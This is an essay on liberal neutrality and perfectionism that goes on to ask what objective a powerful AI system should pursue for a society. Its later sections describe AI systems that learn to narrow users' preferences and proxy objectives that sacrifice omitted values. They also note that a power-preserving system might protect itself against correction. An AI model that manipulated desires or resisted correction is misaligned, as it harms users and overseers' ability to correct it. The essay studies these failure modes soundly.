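In *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), George Sher considers the argument that a government endangers its citizens when it promotes good lives. He answers that legal rights already prevent the worst abuses. If citizens can speak, worship and associate freely, and courts enforce those rights, the government can promote good lives without much danger. Sher points out that the United States funds the arts and regulates public obscenity, partly because of views about what is good, while its citizens keep their rights. He also notes that a neutral government could still oppress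 people for the sake of prosperity or national security.

Clarke (2012), in *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal's Wager*, replies that the American example does not show that people can be safe without neutrality, because the rights themselves may be a form of neutrality. A state can be neutral in its core arrangements, such as its constitution, and perfectionist elsewhere. It might refuse to establish a religion but let towns vote to display nativity scenes. In that case, neutrality at the core would be what protects people, and a state that gave it up might become oppressive.

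Clarke's worry applies even when officials are right about the good. Suppose that God exists and requires a certain kind of worship, so that any life without it is badly impaired. A government that recognized this would seem to have a strong reason to force people to attend services. Perfectionists can answer, as Locke did, that force cannot produce sincere belief. They can also say that there are many kinds of good life, or that a life must be freely chosen to be good. Clarke accepts that these claims would remove the danger if they were true and important enough. But we do not know whether they are, so he recommends a reversed Pascal's wager, in which the safe bet is to keep views about the good out of politics.

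The bet is easier to assess in symbols. Let p be the probability that promoting the good would require oppression, L the harm this would do, and G the benefit of perfectionist policies if it would not. Leaving aside oppression from other motives, neutrality is the better bet when

pL > (1 − p)G.

If p is 1 in 100, L must be more than 99 times as large as G. Pascal could ignore such calculations because he compared a finite cost with an eternity in heaven or hell, but Clarke can't because both of his stakes are finite. He says that we would lose little by giving up perfectionist policies, but Arneson would say that the people of society A lose a great deal. The wager also assumes that a perfectionist state would do whatever the good required. If it recognised firm rights, as Sher proposes, it could keep most of G and avoid most of L.

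Officials' ordinary mistakes are a weaker reason for neutrality than they may seem. Suppose the ministry in society A has a new curriculum that will lead to lives that score 70 if the ministers are right and 10 if they are wrong. The old curriculum leads to lives that score 20. If q is the probability that the ministers are right, the new curriculum has an expected score of 10 + 60q, which is higher than 20 whenever q is more than one in six. Officials who might be wrong have reason to test a policy and reverse it if it fails, as they do in economics or medicine.

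Dishonest officials are a more serious problem, but neutrality may not restrain them very well. A minister who wants to favour his own church can always say that doing so keeps the peace. Relying on rights has a practical advantage, because a judge can establish whether the police have closed a chapel far more easily than she can discover why a minister paid for an orchestra.

Arneson would have to adjust Sher's answer before adopting it, because he denies that civil liberties take strict priority over well-being. If officials could restrict political speech whenever they expected a large enough gain, citizens' protection would depend on the honesty of the officials' estimates. Arneson could say that a constitution should bar officials from restricting these liberties, because governments allowed to weigh them against other goods will usually do so badly. The state would then sometimes have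 to respect a liberty even when his theory favours restricting it.

With such rights in place, Sher and Clarke could agree on many policies, including public funding for orchestras. Schools are a harder case because attendance is compulsory, and Clarke counts teaching an official religion in them as a breach of core neutrality. The ministry's new curriculum might only teach children to play an instrument and give them time to make friends. But if it also taught them that their parents' way of life was worthless, the parents would have a complaint much like that of Virginia's Baptists.

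## Positions between strict neutrality and full perfectionism

Philosophers who find strict neutrality too restrictive need not accept Arneson's whole theory. Several have looked for something a state could promote without judging how everyone should live. We can ask whether each proposal gives a government a reason to prefer society B to society A, where people have the same adequate capabilities but live much worse. We can also ask whether a government that acted on the proposal would be ranking its citizens' ways of life, which Nussbaum considers disrespectful even when nobody is coerced.

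### Navigational agency

Claassen, in *Capabilities in a Just Society* (2018), argues for a "moderate perfectionist liberalism". He starts from social practices, such as workplaces, churches and football leagues, in which people cooperate for some purpose under shared rules. *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism*, a review of the book in Liberal Currents, explains his central idea, navigational agency. People have it if they can decide for themselves which practices to enter and leave, and how to settle conflicts between them. For example, a nurse's hospital might want her to work on Sundays, when her church meets. She has navigational agency if she can change her shifts, her job or her congregation and makes the decision herself, but not if her husband decides for her or she would go hungry without this job.

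The state may promote whatever people need for this kind of agency, including subsistence and a share in politics, and may tax and regulate property to provide it. Beyond that, it stays neutral about which practices people choose. This lets Claassen keep the list of capabilities short. He need not explain why the state should pay for some pastimes and not for skiing, because people can move freely among social practices without being able to ski.

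Claassen combines this with a weaker sufficiency principle. Everyone should reach a minimum, and among people below it, the worse off have priority. But he also holds that political action should stop once citizens have the conditions for living together justly. In this respect he is stricter than Nussbaum, whose list is only a minimum.

Society A meets Claassen's standard. The man who spends his evenings on slot-machine games could join a choir tomorrow or give up the games, and nobody else decides for him. A reviewer in Liberal Currents makes a similar complaint using the example of a group that has suffered discrimination. Its members might all become navigational agents while remaining poorer and less healthy than other people, and the reviewer doubts that Claassen could say what is wrong with this. Claassen could answer that such gaps are often a sign of hidden obstacles, so some members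 lack agency after all. He could not say this about Society A, where nothing stops people from living better.

He could ask for more than the absence of obstacles, since navigational agents must choose "freely and autonomously". Perhaps the man with the games fails this test, because he took them up under the influence of neighbours and advertising and never considered anything else. The schools in A would then have to teach people to reflect on their pursuits. But suppose half the people did so and found better pursuits, while the other half thought it over and went back to their phones. The second half would meet the stricter standard, and their lives would still score 20. The stricter standard is also less neutral, because a farmer who has never questioned his parents' faith would fail it.

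Even on the easier standard, Claassen's state takes a position on how to live. It holds that people should direct their own movement among practices, which some religious communities deny, though it doesn't rank choirs above slot machines. It is unclear how much this matters. In an earlier article, *An Agency-based Capability Theory of Justice* (2017), Claassen called his theory "substantive but non-perfectionist", and the review *Capabilities in a Just Society* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether his moderate perfectionism differs from political liberalism in more than words. As with Raz and Nussbaum, the two views might support the same policies and differ mainly in their reasons, a difference that matters a great deal if Nussbaum's argument from respect is right but very little otherwise.

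### Control over domains of life

In *Capabilities for All?*, Begon (2017) tries to make the capabilities approach more neutral than Nussbaum's version. Nussbaum defines each capability as the opportunity for some functioning that she thinks valuable in any human life. One such functioning is sexual satisfaction, which she includes under bodily integrity. A celibate monk has the opportunity for it and declines, but an asexual person, who feels no sexual desire, cannot have that opportunity and may think her life lacks nothing. If the state offered her an optional treatment and officials justified it by saying that a dignified life requires this opportunity, they would insult her whether or not she accepted.

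Begon would have citizens agree on central domains of life, such as health, sexuality and the senses, instead of on valuable functionings. The state would then give people real power to pursue their own aims in each domain. For a deaf person, this could mean a cochlear implant, but also interpreters, suitable schooling and visible traffic signals. The implant would be an option that some people want, not a cure that everyone needs. People with opposite views about sex could agree that each person should control this part of their life. Even a Puritan could accept having control over recreation, since he could use it to abstain, though he might still resent paying for other people's playgrounds.

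Begon accepts that some people will use this control in ways most of us think are bad. She discusses the Humourless Warrior, a character invented by Claassen and Marcus Düwell, who cannot see the point of laughter and likes using force. She would not provide him with victims, but she might support tax breaks for martial arts clubs, since recreation is a central domain. She would also let adults choose to have a healthy limb removed. But she would not give people cash to spend on whatever they like, because someone who wants a Stradivarius has no claim of justice to one.

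Begon's proposal still relies on some judgements of value. She grants that we can identify the important domains only by thinking about the valuable things people might do in them. This assumes much less than Nussbaum's list does, because an activity can be valuable for some people without being part of every dignified life. Begon also assumes that autonomy matters, but only because it lets people pursue their own view of the good, including by choosing a life of obedience. The state she proposes therefore ranks some domains above others but hardly ranks ways of life.

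It also gives no reason to prefer society B. Begon answers Arneson's objection to useless opportunities by denying that capability theorists ultimately care about the quality of people's lives. If they did, they would measure justice by well-being, and could not explain why it is unjust to deny the vote to someone who does not want it. The man with the slot-machine games controls his own recreation, and Begon holds that justice requires nothing more in this domain.

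Claassen and Begon both approve of A because they ask how much power people have to decide, and the people of A have as much as the people of B. The difference between 20 and 70 comes from what people do with that power. A more demanding account of agency might show that some people in A lack it, but anyone who has it and still lives poorly would meet the standard. The theory could condemn A in every case only if it counted living poorly as proof that a person lacks agency, and it would then be promoting good choices under the name of agency.

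### A public ranking of opportunities

Lowry thinks neutrality prevents us from treating people with disabilities justly. As Sen argued, an official who counts only income and rights overlooks what an impairment keeps a person from doing. To take account of this, the official has to judge which of those things are important.

He might try to stay neutral by counting how many people do each thing. Most people cannot afford a $300 meal, and this does not make them feel like lesser citizens. If McDonald's turned away a small group while serving millions of others, the group would have good reason to feel excluded. But sitting in traffic is also common, and nobody loses their place in the community by avoiding it. Lowry concludes that common activities matter for inclusion when people think they are worth doing. Counting would also overlook uncommon activities that hold smaller groups together,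 such as those of the deaf community.

He therefore proposes public value perfectionism, in which citizens publicly rank opportunities only to identify activities so important that losing the chance to pursue them because of an impairment would damage a person's inclusion or equal standing. Citizens rank the opportunity rather than the activity, so an atheist who sees little value in worship may still agree that the chance to worship matters because of its place in other people's lives. The government would use the ranking to decide where to improve access and which treatments to fund.

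Lowry would not use the ranking to subsidise activities for everyone's benefit. He accepts Will Kymlicka's argument that when a state debates which pursuits are worthwhile, minorities have to defend theirs in terms set by the majority, and may lose. Lowry thinks this risk is acceptable when a policy helps a vulnerable group, for example by providing access for people with disabilities, but not when it aims to improve everyone's life.

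The ranking can still disadvantage people with unusual pursuits. For example, a wheelchair user may love sailing, while her fellow citizens rank access to streets and shops far above access to ships. The state has then publicly treated sailing as less important, though not as worthless. Lowry proposes letting groups in this position, or people who speak for them, organise some of the services themselves.

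As Lowry presents it, the proposal gives no reason to prefer society B, since impairments are not why people in A live badly. He allows that a wider perfectionism would become more attractive if citizens agreed more about what is valuable, or if governments found ways to protect minorities. But even a ranking that covered every opportunity would not favour B, because the two societies offer the same opportunities. To favour B, citizens would have to rank what people do with those opportunities. Lowry's argument is therefore a good argument against strict neutrality, but it gives little support to Arneson.

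### Avoiding bad lives

A state could also ignore the question of which lives are best and try only to avoid producing bad ones. In *Negative Perfectionism*, von Platz (2012) starts from the premises that some human lives are objectively bad and that we should not promote what is objectively bad. He concludes that if a design for a society's main political, legal and economic institutions promotes such lives, that is a reason of justice against the design, though other reasons may outweigh this reason.

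Von Platz takes his example of a bad life from Rousseau's account of *amour-propre*, the kind of self-love that makes us want other people's esteem. It can be healthy, as when Émile, the imaginary pupil in Rousseau's book on education, does something well and enjoys praise from people who can judge it. But it can become inflamed, so that people crave wealth and rank, which only a few can have, and come to envy and deceive one another. Rousseau traced this to institutions. Private property divided people into rich and poor, unequal political power entrenched the division, and eventually some people became other people's masters. Von Platz thinks a life ruled by such cravings would be bad even if the person could somehow be happy and virtuous. If Rousseau is right about the causes, we have a reason to give citizens equal political standing.

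The proposal is about institutions and the kinds of personality they produce, so it gives no direct reason to forbid anything. Von Platz also argues that it leaves people freer than positive perfectionism does. Someone who may choose any number except two and three has infinitely many options, far more than someone who must choose one of those two. The comparison is unfair to perfectionists like Raz, who think there are many good ways to live. Still, it is easier to show that a life of envy is bad than that a scholar's life is better than a farmer's.

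Whether von Platz can criticise society A depends on what makes a life bad. On the weak version of his view, a kind of life is bad if it hinders something that matters for other reasons, such as happiness or a stable and just society. The people of A may be content and law-abiding, and their society may be stable, so he might have no grounds for criticism on this version. On the strong version, some lives are bad in themselves. This is the version that applies to A, though von Platz admits that his argument for it is less conclusive.

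Even then, Rousseau's example does not fit the man with the slot-machine games, who envies nobody and has no interest in rank. To criticise A, we would have to say that a life with very little friendship, understanding or achievement is also objectively bad. Von Platz leaves room for this, since he uses Rousseau only to illustrate what a theory of bad lives might contain. If lives that score 20 are bad in this way, and A's schools and labour laws help to produce them, there is a reason of justice to change those institutions.

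That reason disappears once people's lives are no longer bad. Suppose any life below 30 is bad. Raising everyone in A from 20 to 31 would fully answer the complaint, and negative perfectionism would give no reason to raise them further to 70, even if doing so required no sacrifice. The principle sets a threshold much as Nussbaum's does, but for well-being instead of capability. Von Platz could reply that we know too little to rank lives that are not bad. That is often true, but we can rank two lives when one is better in some respects and worse in none, and a life at 70 may be better than one at 31 in this way.

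A negative perfectionist state ranks some lives below all others and leaves the rest unranked. It therefore judges fewer kinds of life than Raz's state would, but more harshly. Raz implies that a nun could have lived better, while von Platz's state tells some citizens that their lives are bad. In A, it would have to tell everyone this. Blaming institutions makes the judgement less insulting. Workers may welcome a government that says their shifts have left them no time for friends, but the man who likes his games is less likely to welcome a similar message.

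### Moderate perfectionism

Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, argues that the state should promote a wide range of goods, including art, knowledge and human relationships, and discourage ways of life that seriously lack them. He defends this against the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that a policy is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it. Gaus used smoking as an example. People may all value health and pleasure but disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage to health, so some have no conclusive reason to accept a policy against it.

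Mang replies that the state can rely on qualified judgements, such as that hard-drug addiction harms "most, if not all, people". This is a claim about what is bad for people, not what they think is bad. Such judgements allow for exceptions, such as a novelist who needs drugs to do her best work, or a hermit who gains nothing from the company that benefits most people. Mang thinks the evidence puts these judgements beyond reasonable doubt, and that people can accept them whatever their religion or philosophy.

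Mang also limits the means the state may use. Suppose art would do nothing for a man called John. The state would need a far stronger reason than the value of art to make him attend an art course five times a week for three years under threat of prison. But Mang accepts spending a little of John's tax money on museums and voluntary classes, which would leave him free to live as he likes. He compares this to college fees, which pay for job-interview workshops that some students never attend and for scholarships that may help those same students. John should therefore judge the package as a whole rather than item by item, and he should also count the benefit to other people.

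Mang denies that this requires a controversial ranking of goods. Suppose that, out of 100 people, company would add 10 units of well-being to each of 95 lives, and solitude would add 10 to each of the other five. If the state can support only one, supporting company adds 950 units and supporting solitude adds 50. The state can choose company without claiming that it is better than solitude in itself. This is a good answer to the objection that every subsidy insults the people who do not use it.

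The answer works less well for hard drugs. Mang grants that when a state discourages them, it assumes that health and the other goods at stake matter more, for the great majority, than the pleasure of addiction. An addict may think he is an exception, but the state assumes that most people in his position would be wrong to think so. This is still a judgement about how people live, though a milder one than saying that nobody could live well with an addiction.

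Moderate perfectionism gives a clear reason to prefer society B, since friendship and knowledge are good for most people and the people of B have more of both. This reason concerns citizens' welfare, so Mang doesn't need to show that A is unjust. But his limits on how the state may promote welfare could keep A from becoming B. He prefers to avoid direct coercion, including compulsory education, and much of B's advantage comes from its schools. If children already have to attend school for other reasons, a better curriculum adds no further coercion. The state could only invite adults to its museums and choirs, though, and the man with the games might not go.

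Mang's claim that qualified judgements are beyond reasonable doubt is convincing for friendship and hard drugs, which he discusses in detail, but less convincing for art, since an ascetic may hold that art leads everyone astray. He also does not really meet Gaus's requirement, because a libertarian could agree that museums are good for most people and still deny that this justifies taxing him. Mang answers that citizens ought to care about one another's welfare, but this is a reason to reject the requirement rather than a way to satisfy it. Rejecting it is reasonable, though, for the same reason as rejecting the strict argument from legitimacy.

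### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | What the state promotes, and how | Reason to prefer B to A? | Does it rank ways of life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigational agency (Claassen) | The ability to choose among social practices, through public provision and property rules | No | Ranks self-direction above its absence, but not one practice above another |
| Control over domains (Begon) | Power to pursue one's own aims in central areas of life, through services and legal protection | No | Hardly; it ranks areas of life |
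| Public value perfectionism (Lowry) | Highly ranked opportunities for people with disabilities, through better access and treatment | No | Indirectly, by ranking opportunities |
| Negative perfectionism (von Platz) | Institutions that do not produce bad lives, through reform | Yes, if lives in A are bad in themselves, but only until they stop being bad | Ranks bad lives below the rest |
| Moderate perfectionism (Mang) | Many goods, through subsidies and voluntary programmes | Yes | Makes judgements about what is good or bad for most people |

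None of these proposals gives a reason to prefer B that doesn't depend on judging how people live. No other proposal could do so reliably. B is preferable only because people live better there, and neutral reasons, such as parents' wishes, favour it only by chance.

But a state can prefer B without ranking every way of life. It can judge only that certain lives are bad, as von Platz does, or that certain things are good for most people, as Mang does. Someone who finds Raz's ideal of autonomy insulting to nuns could accept either judgement.

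A government could also combine two of the proposals by guaranteeing everyone control over the central domains of life, as Begon wants, and then funding choirs and museums, as Mang wants. The man with the slot-machine games would keep his right to play them, and he would have a choir nearby if he changed his mind. It would be hard to decide how much to spend on each. Giving control strict priority would have the same fault as strict priority in sufficiency principles, because there would always be another service to pay for before the choirs. The government would have to decide how much control is enough, or let a large gain in how people live outweigh a small gain in control.

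## Choosing what a powerful AI system should pursue for a whole society

A legislature that has brought everyone up to Nussbaum's ten thresholds still has reasons to act. Its members can fund choirs because they enjoy music, or shorten the working week because voters asked for it. Nussbaum can therefore offer her list as a partial account of justice and leave others to supply the rest. But an AI system that maximises a score, called its objective, has no other reasons to act, so anything the objective leaves out has no influence on what the system does.

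### The forty spare units

Suppose a country gives such a system a budget of 100 units. Bringing everyone up to every threshold costs 60. Spending the other 40 on better schools, working hours and public culture would raise every life from 20 to 70, turning society A into society B. If the objective rewards only reaching the thresholds, every use of the 40 units scores the same, including wasting them.

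Adding another term to the objective can settle where the money goes, but not in favour of better lives. Suppose the designers included a slight reward for money held in reserve. Let T be 1 if everyone reaches the thresholds and 0 if not, and let x be the amount spent on improving lives beyond that. Once it has set aside the 60 units, the system maximises

MT + e(40 − x),

where M is very large and e is very small. Well-being appears nowhere in the formula, so the best value of x is 0, and all 40 units go into the reserve. Cutting e from a tenth to a millionth makes no difference. A finance minister with the same slight liking for reserves would probably give it up once she saw what the money could do for people.

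Uncertainty has a similar effect even without the extra term. Suppose the first 60 units give a 99 per cent chance that everyone reaches every threshold, and each further 10 units halves the remaining risk. Spending the remaining 40 units would cut the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.06 per cent. A system that maximises the probability of success would spend them all, giving up 50 points of well-being per person for less than one percentage point of certainty. Unlike a legislature, which can decide that it has done enough, such a system will stop only if its designers also specify how much certainty is enough.

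### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about objectives that omit some of what a person values. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise indefinitely. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes and always rises when they do. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy.

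Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers reward only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the system will raise each of these to about 7.1 and reduce the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.

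That is a real loss but not a disaster, because nothing could fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions to show that utility can end up below any given level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

Thresholds stop adding to an objective once everyone has reached them, so the result applies to a threshold-based objective only through its other terms, such as the reward for reserves. It applies much more directly to a list of goods of the kind Arneson favours. If a philosopher lists friendship, knowledge and achievement but forgets play, she can correct her theory when somebody points out the omission. A system that maximises those three goods would keep taking time away from play as long as this produced more of the others.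 It is therefore safer for people to use such a list as a set of reasons than for an AI system to maximise it.

In one of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, the robot holds the omitted attributes at their starting levels while it improves the rest. If the objective omitted well-being, this would keep well-being in society A from falling below 20, but also from rising above it.

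Alternatively, the person could revise the proxy at regular intervals. Her utility will then rise if the proxy always covers the attributes that matter most to her at the time, and if the robot wastes nothing, doesn't obstruct the revisions, and changes the world slowly compared with the time between them. This remedy is more promising, but the proof assumes one person who knows what she values, while a society contains many people who disagree. And if well-being is objective, the contented people of A may be wrong about what matters most, so they could revise the proxy faithfully for years without making their lives better.

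### Satisfied preferences

If an AI system's objective were to satisfy preferences, its designers would not have to decide what is good for anyone. But as Arneson's example of the planner shows, this objective rewards changing a desire as much as satisfying one, and an AI system can change desires without anybody planning it. Suppose a film service scores a point whenever a viewer finishes a film it recommended. A woman with wide tastes finishes 60 out of 100. If a few months of thrillers leave her wanting nothing else, she finishes 90. A system that learns from its score can therefore learn to narrow people's tastes.

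The designers could instead use the preferences people would have had without the system. This would remove the reward for changing people's actual preferences, but nobody can observe the hypothetical ones. If everyone in a country uses the same system, there is not even an unaffected group for comparison.

### Human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that a system should increase people's power to attain whatever goals they might have, without trying to find out what they want. The proposal draws on Sen but has no list of central capabilities. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, explain that such a list is difficult to compile and would require the system to understand a great deal about what human activities mean.

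They treat a goal as a set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be her chances of attaining each possible goal, reduced for delay. With the values they suggest, her power is

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …).

Someone who is certain to attain any one of k goals she chooses has log₂ k bits of power, so doubling the number of goals adds one bit. The measure squares each goal's chance of success before adding them up, which favours reliable goals. Two certain goals give her 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give her log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

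To combine people's power, the system in effect maximises the sum of −2^(−I) over everyone. This is a priority principle, like Arneson's, but applied to power instead of well-being. It strongly protects individuals. If two people have 3 bits each and one loses 1 bit, no gain to the other can make up for it. A system with this objective would therefore have little reason to enrich a few people at everyone else's expense.

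The weakness of this objective is that it treats all possible goals alike. A man who can attain 16 goals has 4 bits. If the system gives him 16 new slot-machine games, and each counts as a separate goal, he has 5 bits. If it instead gives him the chance of one close friendship, he has about 4.1 bits. The designers could count all the games as one goal, but then they would be deciding which differences between goals matter. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the set of possible goals from what language models have learned about human goals. That decision would then depend less on the designers' own views, but it would still have to be made.

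People also do well by giving up options, as when they marry or have a child, and a system that rewards keeping options open has some reason to discourage such choices. People in societies A and B could attain the same goals if they tried, so the objective gives no reason to prefer B.

A system that aims to preserve people's power does better at keeping mistakes correctable, because people can change course later. Heitzig and Potham expect such a system to accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They also expect it to protect itself from harm and disempowerment, which could conflict with accepting correction if the system calculated that people would have less power without it.

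### Capability thresholds and life plans

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari 2023) builds Nussbaum's thresholds into a formal model of when an AI system benefits someone. A person has resources x and personal characteristics c, and lives under social conditions s. She chooses a pattern f of using her resources, and so achieves a combination of functionings b = f(x; s, c). Her freedom, Q, is the set of combinations she could achieve, as in Sen's definition of capability.

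London and Heidari then rate each combination on the ten central capabilities and keep only those that reach every threshold:

Q* = {b in Q such that r(b) ≥ θ(c)}.

Here r(b) is the list of ten ratings and θ(c) is the list of ten thresholds. Everyone is entitled to a Q* that contains at least one possible life. The hospital cleaner failed this joint check, so her Q* is empty. The thresholds depend on c because some people have disabilities so profound that they could never reach the usual level. Nussbaum's thresholds are uniform, but varying them ensures that nobody has an endless claim on resources for a level they cannot reach.

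Above the thresholds, the model uses each person's own values. A function v rates every possible life on each of the person's goals, without adding up the ratings. A life is "maximal" for her if no other available life is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. If a woman cares about her career and her family, and can choose between lives that rate (8, 4), (5, 7) and (4, 4), only the first two are maximal.

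An AI system may interact with her only if it does not empty her Q* and, for each of her maximal lives, leaves her an option at least as good for every goal. It may therefore remove the life at (4, 4). It may not replace (8, 4) with (9, 3), even though her career would go better, because she should decide how much family life to give up for her career.

To benefit her meaningfully, the system must improve either her central capabilities or her ability to carry out her life plans. A voice-controlled speaker that saves her from reaching for her phone usually does neither. So in this model, the 40 spare units can be used to help people with their own plans.

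Whether that would improve the life of the man with the slot-machine games depends on his considered values, which London and Heidari distinguish from passing preferences. If the games satisfy only a passing preference and he would on reflection rather see his friends, the system benefits him by making that easier. If he has thought about it and wants the games, the system benefits him by providing better ones. Under the model, some of the changes that would turn A into B could count as benefits, but only for people whose considered values already support them.

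The system would also have to be very cautious in judging what those values are. The model allows paternalism when, for example, a man absorbed in conversation boards the wrong train and his friend pulls him off. The friend knows where the man wants to go, has no time to explain, and does him no harm out of proportion to the mistake. London and Heidari expect such cases to be rare, because people often misjudge the values of those they interfere with.

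The model has further limits as an objective for a society. It treats a person's values as fixed, so we can't use it to decide when a system may change them. It also concerns individuals and has no rule for whose interests come first when they conflict. Taken literally, the condition on maximal lives would forbid closing a coal mine if one miner's best life depended on the mine staying open, much as the strict test of neutrality let a single citizen block almost any policy.

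London and Heidari offer their conditions as a shared vocabulary for specialists in ethics and AI, not as something for designers to automate. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, similarly use capabilities to audit medical AI tools. Gaps in the list do less damage when people use it this way, because an auditor can still object to a harm the list missed.

### Objective well-being

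Of the four objectives, only well-being as measured by an objective list would direct the 40 units toward society B by design. But a system that maximised it would sacrifice any good missing from the list and apply the designers' weights to everyone, though those weights would be guesses, as the close comparison between Rosa's and Karim's lives showed. An optimiser could reorganise a whole country around a wrong weight, whereas a government that made the same mistake would run some schools badly.

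| Objective | What it rewards | Where the 40 units go | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied preferences | People getting what they want | To what people want, or to changing what they want | Rewards making people easy to satisfy |
| Capability thresholds | Everyone having enough of each central capability | Anywhere, or to any other term in the objective | Ignores how people live above the thresholds |
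| Human power | More attainable goals, above all for people with few | To more options, good or trivial | Does not judge what the options are worth |
| Objective well-being | More of the listed goods | To turning A into B | Sacrifices unlisted goods and enforces mistaken weights |

### A floor without a ceiling

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend or value. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that most of this research has aimed to prevent harm. A system can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or leave them dependent on it. They call this a "floor without ceiling", a phrase that also fits Arneson's complaint about society A. They want systems that remain safe and actively support human flourishing.

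Laukkonen and colleagues would have AI systems recognise four accounts of flourishing, and they decline to choose between them. The accounts identify flourishing with happiness, satisfied desires, a list of objective goods, or the exercise of human excellences. This approach works where the accounts agree, as they usually do about a person who is lonely and wants friends, but not for the man with the slot-machine games, because they disagree about how well he lives.

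Laukkonen and colleagues would let users decide how an assistant guides them. One person might want an assistant that simply follows instructions, while another might authorise it to hold him to his long-term goals when he is tempted to ignore them. The researchers call this second arrangement "consented guidance" and contrast it with a system that imposes goals on people. Such guidance could help many people in society A, but only those who asked for it.

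They apply the same idea to institutions. They think some central control is acceptable for safety but not for positive alignment, because knowledge of what makes lives go well is scattered among many people and places. One authority defining the good life for everybody would become paternalistic or authoritarian. As a contrast, they cite China, where the law requires AI systems to follow "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. They would instead have many bodies adapt systems to different values. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online community might set its own rules for the AI agents working there.

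Letting people choose their own assistants accommodates disagreement well, since my neighbour's assistant need not share my values. It helps less with things people have to share, because a country cannot have a different law on working hours for every citizen and can spend the 40 units only once. Choice also protects adults better than children, because the parent picks the homeschooling package and the child lives with the result. And a market may reward whatever holds people's attention, which is how the man in society A came to his games.

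### Guidance for an assistant

AI companies already publish documents about how their systems should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues describe two. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, ranks instructions from the company, businesses that build on its models, and users to determine which a model should follow when they conflict. A December 2025 update added directives such as being curious and warm. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, issued in January 2026, runs to about eighty pages. It relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions, and describes a character that is honest, caring and open-minded.

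Both documents thus go beyond preventing harm, but Laukkonen and colleagues list as open questions which aspects of well-being a model should support and how it should balance conflicting views of a good life. To get public input, OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec where their views differed from its policies. It rejected some proposals as too risky, including one for customised political content.

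Guidance written for an assistant does not settle what a system should pursue for a whole society. An assistant usually talks to one person, who can ignore its advice or switch to another assistant, and it does not control the public budget. The AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan and others, whose argument Laukkonen and colleagues take up, point out that people who rate a model's answers during training judge whether the answers are helpful and harmless, rather than reporting what they personally want. Those are standards for the role of an assistant. Zhi-Xuan and others would hold each system to the standards of its own role, so an AI tutor would follow the professional ethics of teaching. A good tutor may refuse to do a pupil's homework because she wants him to learn, but that does not entitle her to decide what the whole country should value.

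Assistants could still influence a society even if no one gave them that task. More than a billion people use standalone AI systems every month, according to Laukkonen and colleagues. They also cite Taylor Sorensen and others, who found that standard alignment training can make models' answers less varied and less like the spread of human opinion. If many people take advice from a few similar models, people's ways of life may become less varied, even though each user remains free to disagree.

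### The case for neutrality

Political liberals have a stronger case against a powerful AI system promoting one ideal of the good life than against a ministry doing so. When a ministry is wrong about the good life, families, towns and other countries still do things differently, and a later government can learn from whoever did better. A single system that pursued one ideal everywhere would leave no alternatives to learn from. Citizens can also vote a minister out, but no electorate chose the few specialists who now settle most of the values in leading AI models. Nussbaum's worry about a state that publicly ranks its citizens is also more serious here, because an AI system could arrange people's work, schooling and news to suit its ranking.

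We can estimate how much reversibility matters. Suppose an ideal has an even chance of being right. If it is right, lives under it will score 70, and if it is wrong, they will score 10. Without it they score 20. Consider the total over ten generations:

- If the system rejects the ideal for good, the total is 200.
- If it adopts the ideal permanently, the expected score is 40 per generation, and the total is 400.
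- If people wait one generation to find out whether the ideal is right, they get 20, followed by nine generations at an average of 45, for a total of 425.
- If the system adopts the ideal now and people can drop it after one generation, they get 40 followed by the same nine generations, for a total of 445.

Waiting is better than permanent adoption unless the ideal is more than two-thirds likely to be right. A one-in-six chance was enough to justify the ministry's new curriculum, which the ministers could withdraw. But permanently rejecting the ideal is the worst option. The danger of irreversible error is therefore a strong reason to keep every ideal open to revision, and a weaker reason to exclude ideals altogether.

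The calculation assumes that after one generation people will be able to tell whether the ideal was right. A system that also shaped people's values could take that ability away. Children brought up on a mistaken ideal might sincerely judge their lives excellent, and nobody would think of dropping the ideal. The case for neutrality is therefore very strong when a system has that power.

Neutral objectives can also do permanent damage. A system that met the thresholds and put everything else into reserves would not rank anyone's way of life, but it could keep a country at 20 for generations. When a neutral state leaves good living to parents, churches and newspapers, they still have the time and money to promote it, but a system that controlled all 100 units might leave them with neither. To be neutral in the way political liberals intend, it would have to hand the spare 40 units back.

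### Guaranteed capabilities and revisable aims

This suggests a compromise. The system would secure the thresholds to an agreed level of certainty, say 99 per cent, and then return control of the 40 units to citizens, who would choose aims for the next five years and review them at the end. The system could not try to change people's desires to score better.

The guarantee needs a limit as well as a level of certainty. If people below a threshold had strict priority, there would always be another treatment to provide, and none of the 40 units would be left. London and Heidari's adjustable thresholds help with people who cannot reach the usual level at all. For others below the threshold, citizens would have to decide how much to spend on a small improvement, which means giving up strict priority.

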